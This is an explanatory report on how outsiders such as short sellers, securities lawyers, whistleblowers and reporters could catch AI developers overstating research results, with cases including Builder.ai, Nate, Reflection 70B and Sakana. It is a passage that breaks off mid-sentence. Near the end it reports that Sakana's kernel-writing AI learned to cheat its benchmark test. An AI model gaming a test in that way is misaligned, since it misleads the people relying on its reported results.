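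She could instead short a listed company that depends on OpenAI. Oracle, a software and cloud company, has agreed to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion worth of computing power over several years. Suppose she believes that OpenAI has lied about a research result. If, to use invented figures, she has a 70% chance of being right and exposure would cut Oracle's share price by 5%, a $100 million short position would gain an average of $3.5 million before borrowing costs, easily enough to pay for an investigation.

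A short seller who thinks OpenAI has overstated its research could bet against Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI. But Oracle's share price also responds to its debts, interest rates and sales of its database software. If these move the price by 40% in a typical year, she could lose $40 million on a $100 million bet even if she is right about OpenAI. Exposing the overstatement might not hurt Oracle either, because a developer whose research is going badly may rent more computing power to catch up.

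Shareholders in OpenAI are more direct proxies than its suppliers. Microsoft held about 27% after a reorganisation in October 2025, and a stake of that size would be worth $230 billion at the June valuation. If an exposé cut OpenAI's value by 20%, Microsoft would lose $46 billion, which is only about 1.5% of its value if Microsoft was worth $3 trillion. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is a better proxy because its OpenAI stake makes up much more of its value, but its share price also depends on its majority stake in the chip designer Arm.

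Many investors bet against companies that supply AI developers. *Bets against AI companies spike* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 short sellers had sold about a quarter of the shares of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. These short sellers can profit if demand for computing falls or CoreWeave's debts become too expensive, so they have little reason to check a particular developer's research.

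### Contracts on valuations and events

Some cryptocurrency exchanges offer contracts that track the estimated valuation of a private company. The two sides pay each other as the estimate moves, so nobody has to borrow a share. These contracts are more specific than a bet on Oracle, but the estimate has to come from occasional funding rounds, scarce private sales or trading in the contract itself. A trader with proof of a false claim profits only if other traders believe her or she can keep the position open until the company raises money or lists.

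Prediction markets, where a contract typically pays $1 if a stated event happens, also put a price on Anthropic before it listed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz inferred from these prices that the company's value had fallen by about 4% on news of slower revenue growth. Such prices can therefore react to news about a single private company, though this news was financial.

The amounts at stake can be tiny. In April 2026, a contract that would pay out if Anthropic did not list by the end of June cost 97 cents, with $28,100 in available liquidity and $592 in trading over the previous day (orrery.me, *Will Anthropic not IPO by June 30, 2026?*). Even a bettor who could put the whole $28,100 on the winning side at that price would have made only about $870. Other contracts probably offered more, since this outcome was nearly certain by then. But a short seller who spends $0.8 million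 on research, as in the battery example, would have to win at least that much from people betting against her. In a thin market, her own purchases would push up the price long before she could win that much.

A prediction market could in principle offer a contract on whether a particular benchmark result is genuine, but somebody would have to decide the answer, and companies seldom admit that they lied. Popular contracts on which company has the best AI model avoid this problem by paying out according to a public leaderboard. However, a trader who discovers that a developer has cheated on the leaderboard would still lose by betting against it, unless the people running the leaderboard corrected the ranking before the contract settled.

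### What SpaceX's short sellers were betting on

SpaceX is the best test so far of whether heavy short selling exposes false technical claims at an AI developer. In late July 2026, short sellers had sold short about 30% of its shares available to trade, according to an estimate by the data firm S3 Partners, cited in Brunskill's *Short-sellers bank billions betting against SpaceX*. The average for S&P 500 companies was 3.7%.

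Another data firm, Ortex, estimated that about 360 million SpaceX shares were out on loan, or 56% of those available to trade, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Short sellers notch US$15.5 billion profit as SpaceX shares slide* (2026). The two firms may be measuring different things, because not everyone who borrows a share sells it short. Their estimates of short sellers' paper profits, $15.5 billion from Ortex and almost $8 billion from S3, differ by about the same proportion as their share figures.

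Short sellers made these profits because the share price fell, which did not require anyone to expose a lie. The Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg attributed the short selling to SpaceX's high valuation, and the weak share price partly to worries about debt-funded spending on AI. Brunskill adds that investors feared overspending on the unproven Starship rocket. They also feared an increase in the number of shares available to trade, which was due to rise from 639 million to 5.33 billion by the end of the year as lock-ups expired. A trader could make all of these arguments without checking xAI's claims about its technology.

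The bet also quickly became dangerous. SpaceX's shares rose 35% between August 5 and August 12, so a short seller who had carefully investigated xAI and shorted the stock on the first date would have lost more than a third of the position's initial value in a week. Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had warned in July that firms keeping a large short position in the company were unlikely to survive.

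Short interest then fell from about 34% to 11%, as Terzo reports in *Are SpaceX Shares at the Beginning of a Trillion-Dollar Short Squeeze?* (2026). This looks like a mass retreat, but most of the fall probably came from the lock-up:

1. At 34% of 639 million shares, short sellers had sold about 217 million.
2. The first expiry released 911 million more, making about 1.55 billion available to trade.
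3. The same 217 million would then be 14% of the total, even if nobody had closed a position.
4. A figure of 11% implies about 170 million shares sold short, so short sellers had bought back only about a fifth.

Just before those shares became available, borrowers had taken 95% of the SpaceX stock that lenders were offering. Traders shorting SpaceX over its valuation had left very little stock for anyone who wanted to short it because of evidence about xAI. High short interest may attract investigators, but it can also make shorting harder and more expensive for them.

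On August 12 SpaceX released a model, Grok 4.6, which Musk promoted as the best in AI. A short seller had no advantage in checking that claim, since rivals and customers could test the model themselves. Her research would be more valuable for claims about unreleased models or the company's internal work.

### Has a short seller attacked an AI developer's research?

The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, criticised OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk* (2026) reports that he argued their chief executives' warnings about dangerous AI could also help them compete and sell shares. Burry may be right about their incentives, but a motive to exaggerate is not evidence that a particular technical claim is false. His remarks are much closer to investors'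 general doubts about Theranos than to Hindenburg's report on Nikola.

Short sellers do not appear to have published a report like Hindenburg's on the research claims of any leading AI developer, although one could exist that drew little attention. This absence means very little for Anthropic so far, because Hindenburg published 98 days after Nikola's listing and Anthropic had been listed for only 16 days by December 5. Short sellers had more time with SpaceX, which had been listed for almost six months, but they may have found nothing false or may have had easier ways to make money.

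Anthropic's first days of trading also show how hard it would be to profit from exposing a modest technical overstatement. On November 24 its shares fell 13% to below $76 for no clear reason, and almost 500,000 options contracts had traded by noon, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). If proof of a false claim was likely to lower the price by 3%, a short seller who was right about the claim could easily still lose money.

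Short interest in Anthropic was rising as the end of a lock-up approached, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*. The timing suggests at least some traders were betting that the supply of shares would increase, as they had at SpaceX.

### What a registration statement adds

Before a company lists, its claims about technology may be scattered across blog posts, interviews and confidential presentations to investors. When it files to list, it puts the claims it considers important in a registration statement, a dated public document that its chief executive and most of its directors sign. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on June 1, according to Anthropic (2026), and published the document in late October.

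A company that starts with a confidential draft must publish all its drafts at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Reporters and short sellers can then compare the versions. If a company weakened a claim between June and November, they would want to know what its lawyers or the SEC had asked about it. They can't make this comparison for OpenAI while its draft remains confidential.

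The SEC does not certify the contents of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". SEC staff do review the drafts and often ask a company to support striking figures. They normally publish this correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect, so Anthropic's would appear around mid-December at the earliest.

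The main legal difference comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. If a registration statement contains a false statement of material fact, investors who bought shares from the offering can sue without proving intent to deceive, and usually without proving that they read or relied on the statement. The company has almost no defence if the statement was false and material, although it can reduce the damages by showing that the shares fell for another reason. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they investigated reasonably, so the banks have good reason to ask for the records behind an important claim.

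Damages depend on the offering price. If an investor sued when Anthropic's shares were at $76, she could recover at most the $83 offering price minus $76, or $7 a share, even if she had paid $111.50. Across roughly 980 million shares, that would be about $6.9 billion. This ceiling assumes that a false statement caused the entire fall, and nothing suggests that one did.

Investors must also show that their shares came from the offering. This is fairly easy while only those shares are trading, but becomes much harder once a lock-up ends and older shares enter the market. Section 11 is therefore most useful in the first months after a listing, though it can still help if somebody exposes the falsehood later and investors can trace their shares.

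Investor lawsuits are a poor way to find evidence. In federal court, investors generally can't demand a company's internal documents until a judge has decided that their case is strong enough to proceed, so they first need specific evidence from a short seller, journalist or whistleblower.

### Testing the 90% figure

Anthropic disclosed in its registration statement that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. It also said that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief from a Chinese financial news site. No public evidence contradicts either figure.

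The code figure probably matters to investors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If Claude were doing far less of the company's programming than Anthropic claimed, investors would have reason to doubt how close it was to that goal.

Some headlines broadened the claim. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) attributes 90% of Anthropic's code to Claude, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) applies the figure to Claude's own code. The claim in the filing covers contributions in a single month. If a company had 10 million lines of code and added another million in September, an AI that wrote 90% of the additions would have written only about 8% of the resulting 11 million lines that month. It might also have written much of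 the older code, but the September figure would not show that.

The meaning of "contribution" could matter even more. Suppose engineers make 100 changes of 10 lines each and Claude makes 10 changes of 900 lines each. Claude has then written 90% of the lines but made only about 9% of the changes. Both figures are correct, but if an honest company reported one and a critic measured the other, the critic could wrongly accuse it of lying.

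Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code and that its engineers' average daily code in 2026 was 45 times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote exactly 90%, people wrote 4.5 times as much code per engineer as the 2024 total, which seems unlikely if they now spend much of their time directing Claude. For people to have written no more than the 2024 total, Claude's share would have to be at least 44/45, or about 98%. That is still "more than 90%", so the figures are compatible, but they suggest either that Claude's true share was well above 90% or that the two figures measure code differently. They also cover slightly different periods.

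To test the claim properly, an outsider would need:

1. Anthropic's definition of a contribution, including whether it counts tests, copied code and automatically generated files;
2. the full record of changes to its code in September, including those to private projects;
3. the rule for deciding whether Claude or an engineer wrote a change that both had worked on;
4. a random sample of the changes, with enough history to see how much people rewrote.

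Claude's coding tool can label changes with Claude's name, so anyone could count the labels in Anthropic's public projects. But those projects may not resemble its private ones, and engineers can switch the labels off. An employee with access to the private records could check much more in an afternoon, if she knew which definition the company had used.

### The same claim in a blog post

Outside its registration statement, Anthropic also announced in September 2026, two months before the listing, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). An outsider would find this even harder to test than the code figure, because it depends on a judgement about what counts as leading. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings from its own models.

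If Anthropic had published the 90% figure only in a blog post, an investor who thought it was false would normally have had to sue under Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud. Her chances would have depended partly on whether the company was listed at the time:

| | Registration statement for a first offering | Blog post while private | Blog post after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an investor prove intent or recklessness? | No | Yes | Yes |
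| Must she prove that she relied on the claim? | Usually not | Yes | Courts usually presume it |
| Can the banks that sold the shares be liable? | Yes, unless they investigated reasonably | Only if they took part in the deception | Only if they took part in the deception |
| Does the legal safe harbour protect a forecast with proper warnings? | No | No | Yes |

The safe harbour doesn't apply to the 90% figure, because that figure describes a month that had already ended. It matters more for statements such as Anthropic's suggestion, reported by Europa Press, that it is close to a drastic acceleration in progress thanks to AI. The safe harbour doesn't cover an initial public offering, although judges may still take specific warnings into account. Now that Anthropic is listed and reports to the SEC, it can make the same prediction in a blog post with more legal protection than it had in its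 prospectus.

A company can quietly change a blog post, as Theranos did with its website while Carreyrou was investigating. It can also amend a registration statement, but the earlier public version stays in the SEC's database, where a detector can find it years later.

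## Employees and reporters as sources on AI developers

An engineer at an AI developer sometimes needs only an afternoon to check a figure that no short seller could test. Whether she can safely tell anyone the result depends on what the claim was about, whom she tells and whether the company is publicly listed.

Suppose a private developer in San Francisco announces that its AI "led" 40% of its research projects last quarter and defines leading as choosing the experiments. The company repeats the figure to investors while raising $5 billion. The engineer who compiled the data knows that the AI chose the experiments in only 15% of the projects. An executive reached 40% by also counting every project in which the AI had written some of the code.

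### Which laws would protect her

No US law specifically protects employees who report exaggerated research. They have to fit their complaint under a law about something else, usually fraud or public danger.

| Law | Does it reach a private developer? | Does it cover the 40% figure? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower programme (Dodd-Frank Act) | Yes | Yes, if the figure misled investors |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Generally not | Yes, if the developer is listed |
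| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company broke a law |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only if it concerns catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No, it has no protection for employees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes | Probably, if the company broke a law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes | Only if it counts as an "AI violation" |
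| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Yes, for work in the EU | Only if the company breached EU law in an area the directive covers |

The employee's strongest option is to report to the SEC, because the developer used the false figure to sell shares. She could report anonymously through a lawyer. If the developer found out and fired her for reporting, she could sue under Dodd-Frank for her job back and twice her lost pay.

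No agreement an employee has signed can lawfully stop her from reporting a suspected violation to the SEC, because the agency's Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to obstruct such a report. Even threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* notes that the SEC has brought cases without evidence that the company enforced the offending clause. According to NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, unlawful clauses include those that make employees give up a whistleblower award, ask permission before contacting a regulator, or tell the company soon afterwards.

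The law firm Willkie points out that the SEC has used the rule against private companies that sold securities privately. Almost every AI start-up fits that description. The company need not be large. *Think Because You Are a Private Company*, a law firm's note to clients, describes a September 2023 case against Monolith Resources, a clean technology company with 236 employees.

Dodd-Frank would not protect the engineer if she told only her manager. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal complaints about securities fraud, but mainly at listed companies and their subsidiaries. An engineer at Anthropic could therefore rely on it in December 2026 but probably not in October, before the listing. xAI's staff gained the same protection when SpaceX listed. OpenAI's confidential draft filing doesn't bring its employees under the law. They could argue that OpenAI is a contractor to Microsoft, which is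 listed, but courts have tended to accept that argument only for frauds connected to the listed company.

In California, an older law fills much of this gap. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, protects an employee who tells a government agency or a manager about something she reasonably believes violates a state or federal law, such as misleading investors. The law covers every industry but excludes contractors, whom AI developers often hire to test their models.

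### Laws written for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It was the first state law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers, but it would do little for this engineer. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

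SB 53 also prohibits the largest developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. An inflated research figure makes an AI look more capable than it is, and so, if anything, more dangerous. The engineer might have a case if the developer's published safety framework required extra precautions once AI led a certain share of research, because the figure would then also be relevant to whether the company was following its framework.

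The San Francisco Public Press article *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traces how legislators narrowed the bill between September 2 and September 5, 2025. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, but in the final version only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report danger. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that developers had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and that broader protection would invite abuse.

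An employee who has evidence of a crime or a securities violation has more than an "illusion" of protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may still report a breach of the law, including SB 53, under the older section 1102.5. The complaint about penalties is harder to answer, because the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53 but only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. An employee can also sue for damages, which is probably the greater deterrent.

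New York went further in the same direction. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally protected employees and contractors who reported safety concerns, but the amended version, signed in March 2026, removed that protection, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still bans false statements, but again only those about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks. If the engineer worked in New York, she would have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. That section has covered former employees and independent contractors since 2022, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022), so a contractor has better protection in New York than in California.

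Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". The 40% figure isn't a security vulnerability, so the engineer would have to argue that deceiving investors about AI is an AI violation. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*.

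The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it lists. In late 2025 the EU opened a secure online tool for reporting concerns about AI companies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The tool is useful mainly to people who know of a breach of the EU's AI Act. Inflating a figure in a presentation to American investors probably isn't such a breach, though inflating it in documents the developer had to give EU regulators might be.

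The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if she first reported to an authority that failed to act in time. The engineer has no comparable protection under American law. Federal trade secret law gives her immunity if she confidentially discloses a secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but not if she sends it to a newspaper. A careful lawyer would probably tell her to file with the SEC before raising the matter at work, and not to copy more files than she needs.

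### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies' treatment of departing staff became a public issue in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI had asked people who left to agree never to criticise it and to keep that agreement secret. William Saunders, who had resigned from the company that February, later told a Senate committee that anyone who refused "would lose all the equity" they had.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees with concerns, this put about $2 million in shares at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI cites an online post claiming that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would drop them and would not cancel anyone's vested shares.

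The agreements could have broken the law even if OpenAI never took back a share. The SEC fined D. E. Shaw, a private investment adviser, $10 million over partly similar exit terms. According to CFO Dive, departing employees would lose their post-employment benefits unless they stated that they hadn't acted as whistleblowers with any federal agency. The comparison isn't exact, because a promise not to criticise a company in public differs from a promise not to report it to a regulator.

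In July 2024 insiders complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to prevent such reports. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action since.

OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer criticises it for lacking detail and for sending complaints through the legal department, whose job is to defend the company. Most of its rivals published no policy. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Zhipu declined to answer. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy in late 2025. One company, which AIWI's founder would not name, sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for companies to publish their policies.

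Even a generous policy covers only what the company chooses to include. The engineer with the 40% figure would need to know whether "concerns" included false statements to investors or only dangerous models, and who would investigate if the executive behind the figure outranked everyone in the legal department.

### Many warnings about danger, few about progress

Most AI insiders who have spoken out were worried about what the technology might do. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop silencing staff who want to warn the public about risks, including human extinction. They did not ask for protection for people who think a company is exaggerating its progress.

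Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company in June 2026, claiming it had fired him for pressing for safety measures on its chatbot, Grok (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). A researcher who left Anthropic that September said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also joined public campaigns on AI policy (International Business Times, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within*, 2026).

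AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarises 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns without giving their names. Most involve dangerous or offensive output, weak safety testing, military work or the conduct of executives. Only two are mainly about progress:

- **Llama 4:** Meta engineers told reporters that the largest version of the company's new model was not ready. Meta had also submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 for a public ranking.
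- **Stargate:** insiders revealed that six months after OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data centre plan at the White House, they had not completed a single deal.

Stargate is a doubtful example because the promise to spend $500 billion was a forecast, and slow progress afterwards doesn't show that anyone lied about the facts at the time. That leaves Llama 4 as the only clear case of overstated research among the 16.

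This count doesn't measure how often insiders expose inflated claims, because AIWI was looking for safety concerns. It had tracked 30 anonymous cases over the period and set aside the 14 that did not fit, some of which may have been about progress. AIWI's *Inside AI #16* mentions a 2,000-word essay by Tijmen Blankevoort, a departing Meta researcher. He described cultural problems that he said had slowed the team behind Llama, but he did not accuse Meta of lying about its progress.

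There may also be few inflated claims to report, at least about released models, which customers can test. The lack of reports is less reassuring for figures about internal work.

Conscience may explain part of the difference. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and money played a part for 27%. An engineer who thinks her employer might kill people has a stronger reason to risk her career than one who thinks it has misled some venture capitalists. But people do report lies about money. Fraud was the most common type of wrongdoing in the sample, at 23%, slightly ahead of safety violations. Investors misled by an AI developer are also far more sympathetic victims when they are members of the public than when they are funds.

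### What keeps staff quiet

Employees given shares by an AI developer have a powerful reason to say nothing, especially at a private company, where they often can't sell the shares before they speak. SB 53 protects pay and benefits but does not mention threats to take back shares.

A stock market listing loosens this hold by letting employees sell shares. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). An employee with $5 million in shares could have sold $500,000 worth, enough to pay for a good lawyer and a year or two without work. But if she already knew that an important published figure was false, selling before the public found out could be insider trading, so the employees who most need the money may not be allowed to sell.

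The evidence on what happens to whistleblowers' careers is mixed. Employers retaliated against between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied, and between 43% and 57% suffered career harm. The sample includes only famous cases in which the whistleblower got the information out, and none of them worked at an AI developer. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested a colleague's dismissal, recalled being "just so terrified" that she would never work in technology again. Of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection, three founded organisations and one kept his job. Another, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after reporting safety problems at Tesla, received about £10,000 and remains unemployed.

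People who warn about danger can find work in a field that values them for it. For example, Kim became president of the non-profit Center for AI Safety days before he sued xAI. Someone who exposes an inflated research figure has no similar group of employers to turn to. Her best prospects are rival developers, who may wonder what she would say about their own figures.

Reporters have many potential sources at the large AI developers, which employ thousands of people who often move between companies. By February 2026, half of xAI's founding team had left. A company can't fire a former employee for talking to a reporter, though she probably still has a confidentiality agreement. She also now gains if her old company looks bad, which reporters should take into account.

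Numbers help because only one person has to speak. If each person who knows about a false claim has an independent 2% chance of disclosing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is:

- about 10% if 5 people know (1 − 0.98⁵);
- about 64% if 50 people know (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

The 2% is an invented figure, and colleagues don't decide independently, since each can see what happened to the last person who complained. Dozens of people worked on Nikola's first truck, and its secret still lasted for years. A large staff also helps less with a figure like the 40%, because hundreds of engineers know whether the AI led their own project, but perhaps five people have seen the total.

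Nobody has properly measured how willing AI staff are to report an inflated claim. In interviews for AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, many current and former employees said they did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system, but the interviews can't show how common this is. AIWI has since been running an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at six developers, but does not appear to have published any results. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a study that found that workplace culture prevents engineers from acting on ethical risks they recognise, and the researchers plan a larger survey. Answers to questions about ethics or danger would not necessarily show what staff do about a misleading statistic.

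### What reporters can confirm

Reporters learn a good deal about what happens inside AI developers. More than 30 current and former xAI workers spoke to Business Insider for one story in September 2025, and eight people who knew OpenAI's testing process spoke to the Financial Times for another. Whistleblowers often turn to the press late, after trying to raise the problem internally. In Beri and Baker's sample, half made their first report to somebody outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to somebody outside it.

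The number of sources matters less than whether other evidence supports them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days, and METR, an outside organisation that had evaluated the company's models, backed up the account. When Reuters obtained a 200-page Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, Meta confirmed that the document was real. Engineers told reporters that Meta's largest Llama 4 model was not ready, and readers could check this claim by waiting to see whether the company released the model.

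A reporter would find the 40% figure harder to confirm. She might get the engineer's spreadsheet, but the developer could reply that it was a draft or used a different definition. She would want the message in which the executive asked for the broader count, or a second person who had seen both numbers.

A reporter could try the approach that worked for Carreyrou, who asked former Theranos staff how many tests the company ran on its own device. Suppose she asks the leaders of 20 projects whether the AI chose their experiments, and three say yes. If the true share were 40% and the 20 were a random sample, she would hear three or fewer yeses only about 1.6% of the time. People who agree to talk to reporters aren't a random sample, and those who are unhappy may have worked on the projects where the AI did worst. The result would still be hard for the company to dismiss if the 20 came from many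 teams.

Asking project leaders would also protect the engineer. Quoting a spreadsheet that only five people have seen almost identifies the source, whereas hundreds of people could have told a reporter about a single project. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. They gave it news articles, and it searched for the employees who had had access to the leaked information.

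Some of the news organisations best placed to investigate AI developers also do business with them. The owners of The Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, Business Insider and WIRED signed agreements in 2023 or 2024 that let OpenAI use their articles. The Journal reported that its owner's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. A deal that large gives a publisher a reason to avoid offending OpenAI, even if nobody tells an editor to drop a story.

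Publishers generally answer that their commercial staff negotiate these deals and that editors decide independently what to print. Newspapers also often disclose the deals in articles about the companies. Their coverage gives some support to this answer. In 2025, after the agreements were in place, the Journal published an account of Sam Altman's alleged lies to OpenAI's board, the Financial Times published its story on rushed safety tests, and WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. The Journal had also published damaging reports on Theranos despite Murdoch's $125 million stake in the company. But outsiders would not know about stories that editors quietly decided not to pursue, so the published ones can't rule out a subtler influence.

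The New York Times has been suing OpenAI for copyright infringement since December 2023, so OpenAI could easily dismiss even an accurate exposé by the paper as biased. Short sellers' bets against Wirecard similarly made it easier to dismiss the reporters who were right about that company.

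## Overstated AI results that outsiders have caught

In August 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did most of the coding at Engineer.ai, a British start-up that advertised AI that could build apps. Employees told the newspaper that the company was exaggerating its abilities to attract customers and investors, according to ITPro's *The latest example of FOMO investing*. After the article, the company renamed itself Builder.ai, won backing from Microsoft and Qatar's state investment fund, and raised about $230 million in 2023. It stayed in business until May 2025.

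### Two start-ups that relied on people

The Journal's article came nine months after Engineer.ai had raised $29.5 million. Coverage of that funding round already described the product as a combination of AI and people, so the dispute was over how much of the work the AI did. Customers could not tell, because a finished app looks the same whether AI or people wrote the code. A former executive had sued the company in February 2019, saying it had fired him for pointing out problems.

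Builder.ai's lenders eventually caused its collapse over concerns about its sales. Viola Credit, which had lent it $50 million, seized $37 million from its accounts and left it with $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Builder.ai had told lenders to expect $220 million in sales for 2024, but actual sales were about $50 million (Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025)). Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) reports an allegation that Builder.ai and the Indian company VerSe had billed each other for roughly equal amounts since 2021.

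In May 2025, a viral post claimed that Builder.ai's AI had really been 700 engineers in India, and news sites around the world repeated it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* cites several former engineers who said the story was false. It probably spread so easily because it resembled the Journal's 2019 report. An investor who had learned about Builder.ai only from the May headlines would have misunderstood what the company did wrong.

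The case against Nate, a shopping app, is clearer. Its founder, Albert Saniger, launched the app in July 2020 and told investors that its AI completed purchases on any shopping site without human help. Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors, many of them in the Philippines, did the work by hand and that the automation rate was "effectively zero percent". The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2022, about two years after the launch, that Nate was using human labour (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors and the SEC charged Saniger in April 2025, roughly three years after the article, and said that he had raised about $42 million from investors, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025).

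Customers can use a product without being able to tell that a claim about it is false, as happened with Nate. Someone who ordered a pair of trainers received them whether software or a contractor had filled in the form. An outsider needed to know how the form was filled in to check Nate's claim, but only its staff and contractors could see that.

### Claims that users could test

Some AI developers release their systems, so anyone with suitable computers can repeat the tests behind their claims. On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the start-up HyperWrite, released the language model Reflection 70B. He called it "the world's top open-source model" and said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark (standard set of test questions) he had tried, as Davison recounts in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*.

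Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran one of these benchmarks on the released files within three days. Reflection scored the same as Llama 3 70B, an older free model from Meta, and well below Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer had described Reflection as an improved version of Llama 3.1, but the score suggested that his changes had made the model worse.

Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the files, and he let Artificial Analysis use a private copy over the internet. That copy did better, but not as well as he had claimed, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Testers could not see which model was producing the private copy's answers, and some users suspected that it was another company's. Sahil Chaudhary, whose firm had supplied the training data, said he did not know why Reflection's answers sometimes identified it as Anthropic's Claude. He also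 admitted that he could not reproduce the scores he had given Shumer (VentureBeat).

Five days after the announcement, Shumer apologised for having got "ahead of himself". Chaudhary published an explanation about a month later and said he had reproduced all but two of the scores. Yuchen Jin, who had helped to host the model, counted at least four that had changed. VentureBeat reported that a Reddit user had pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that fitted his story.

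Users established within days that the released model fell short of its reported scores, but they never established why. Rerunning the model could not show whether Shumer made an honest error by believing the scores Chaudhary gave him or overstated his results knowing those scores were wrong.

Outsiders took about a day to discredit a speed claim by Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), released on February 20, described a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Sakana said that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use. One user tried a kernel and found that it ran three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a bug in the testing code and noticed that Sakana had run its own test twice "with wildly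 different results", according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*.

Sakana's AI had learned to cheat the test. The makers of KernelBench, a benchmark for this kind of program, later described several common tricks in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. One works roughly like this:

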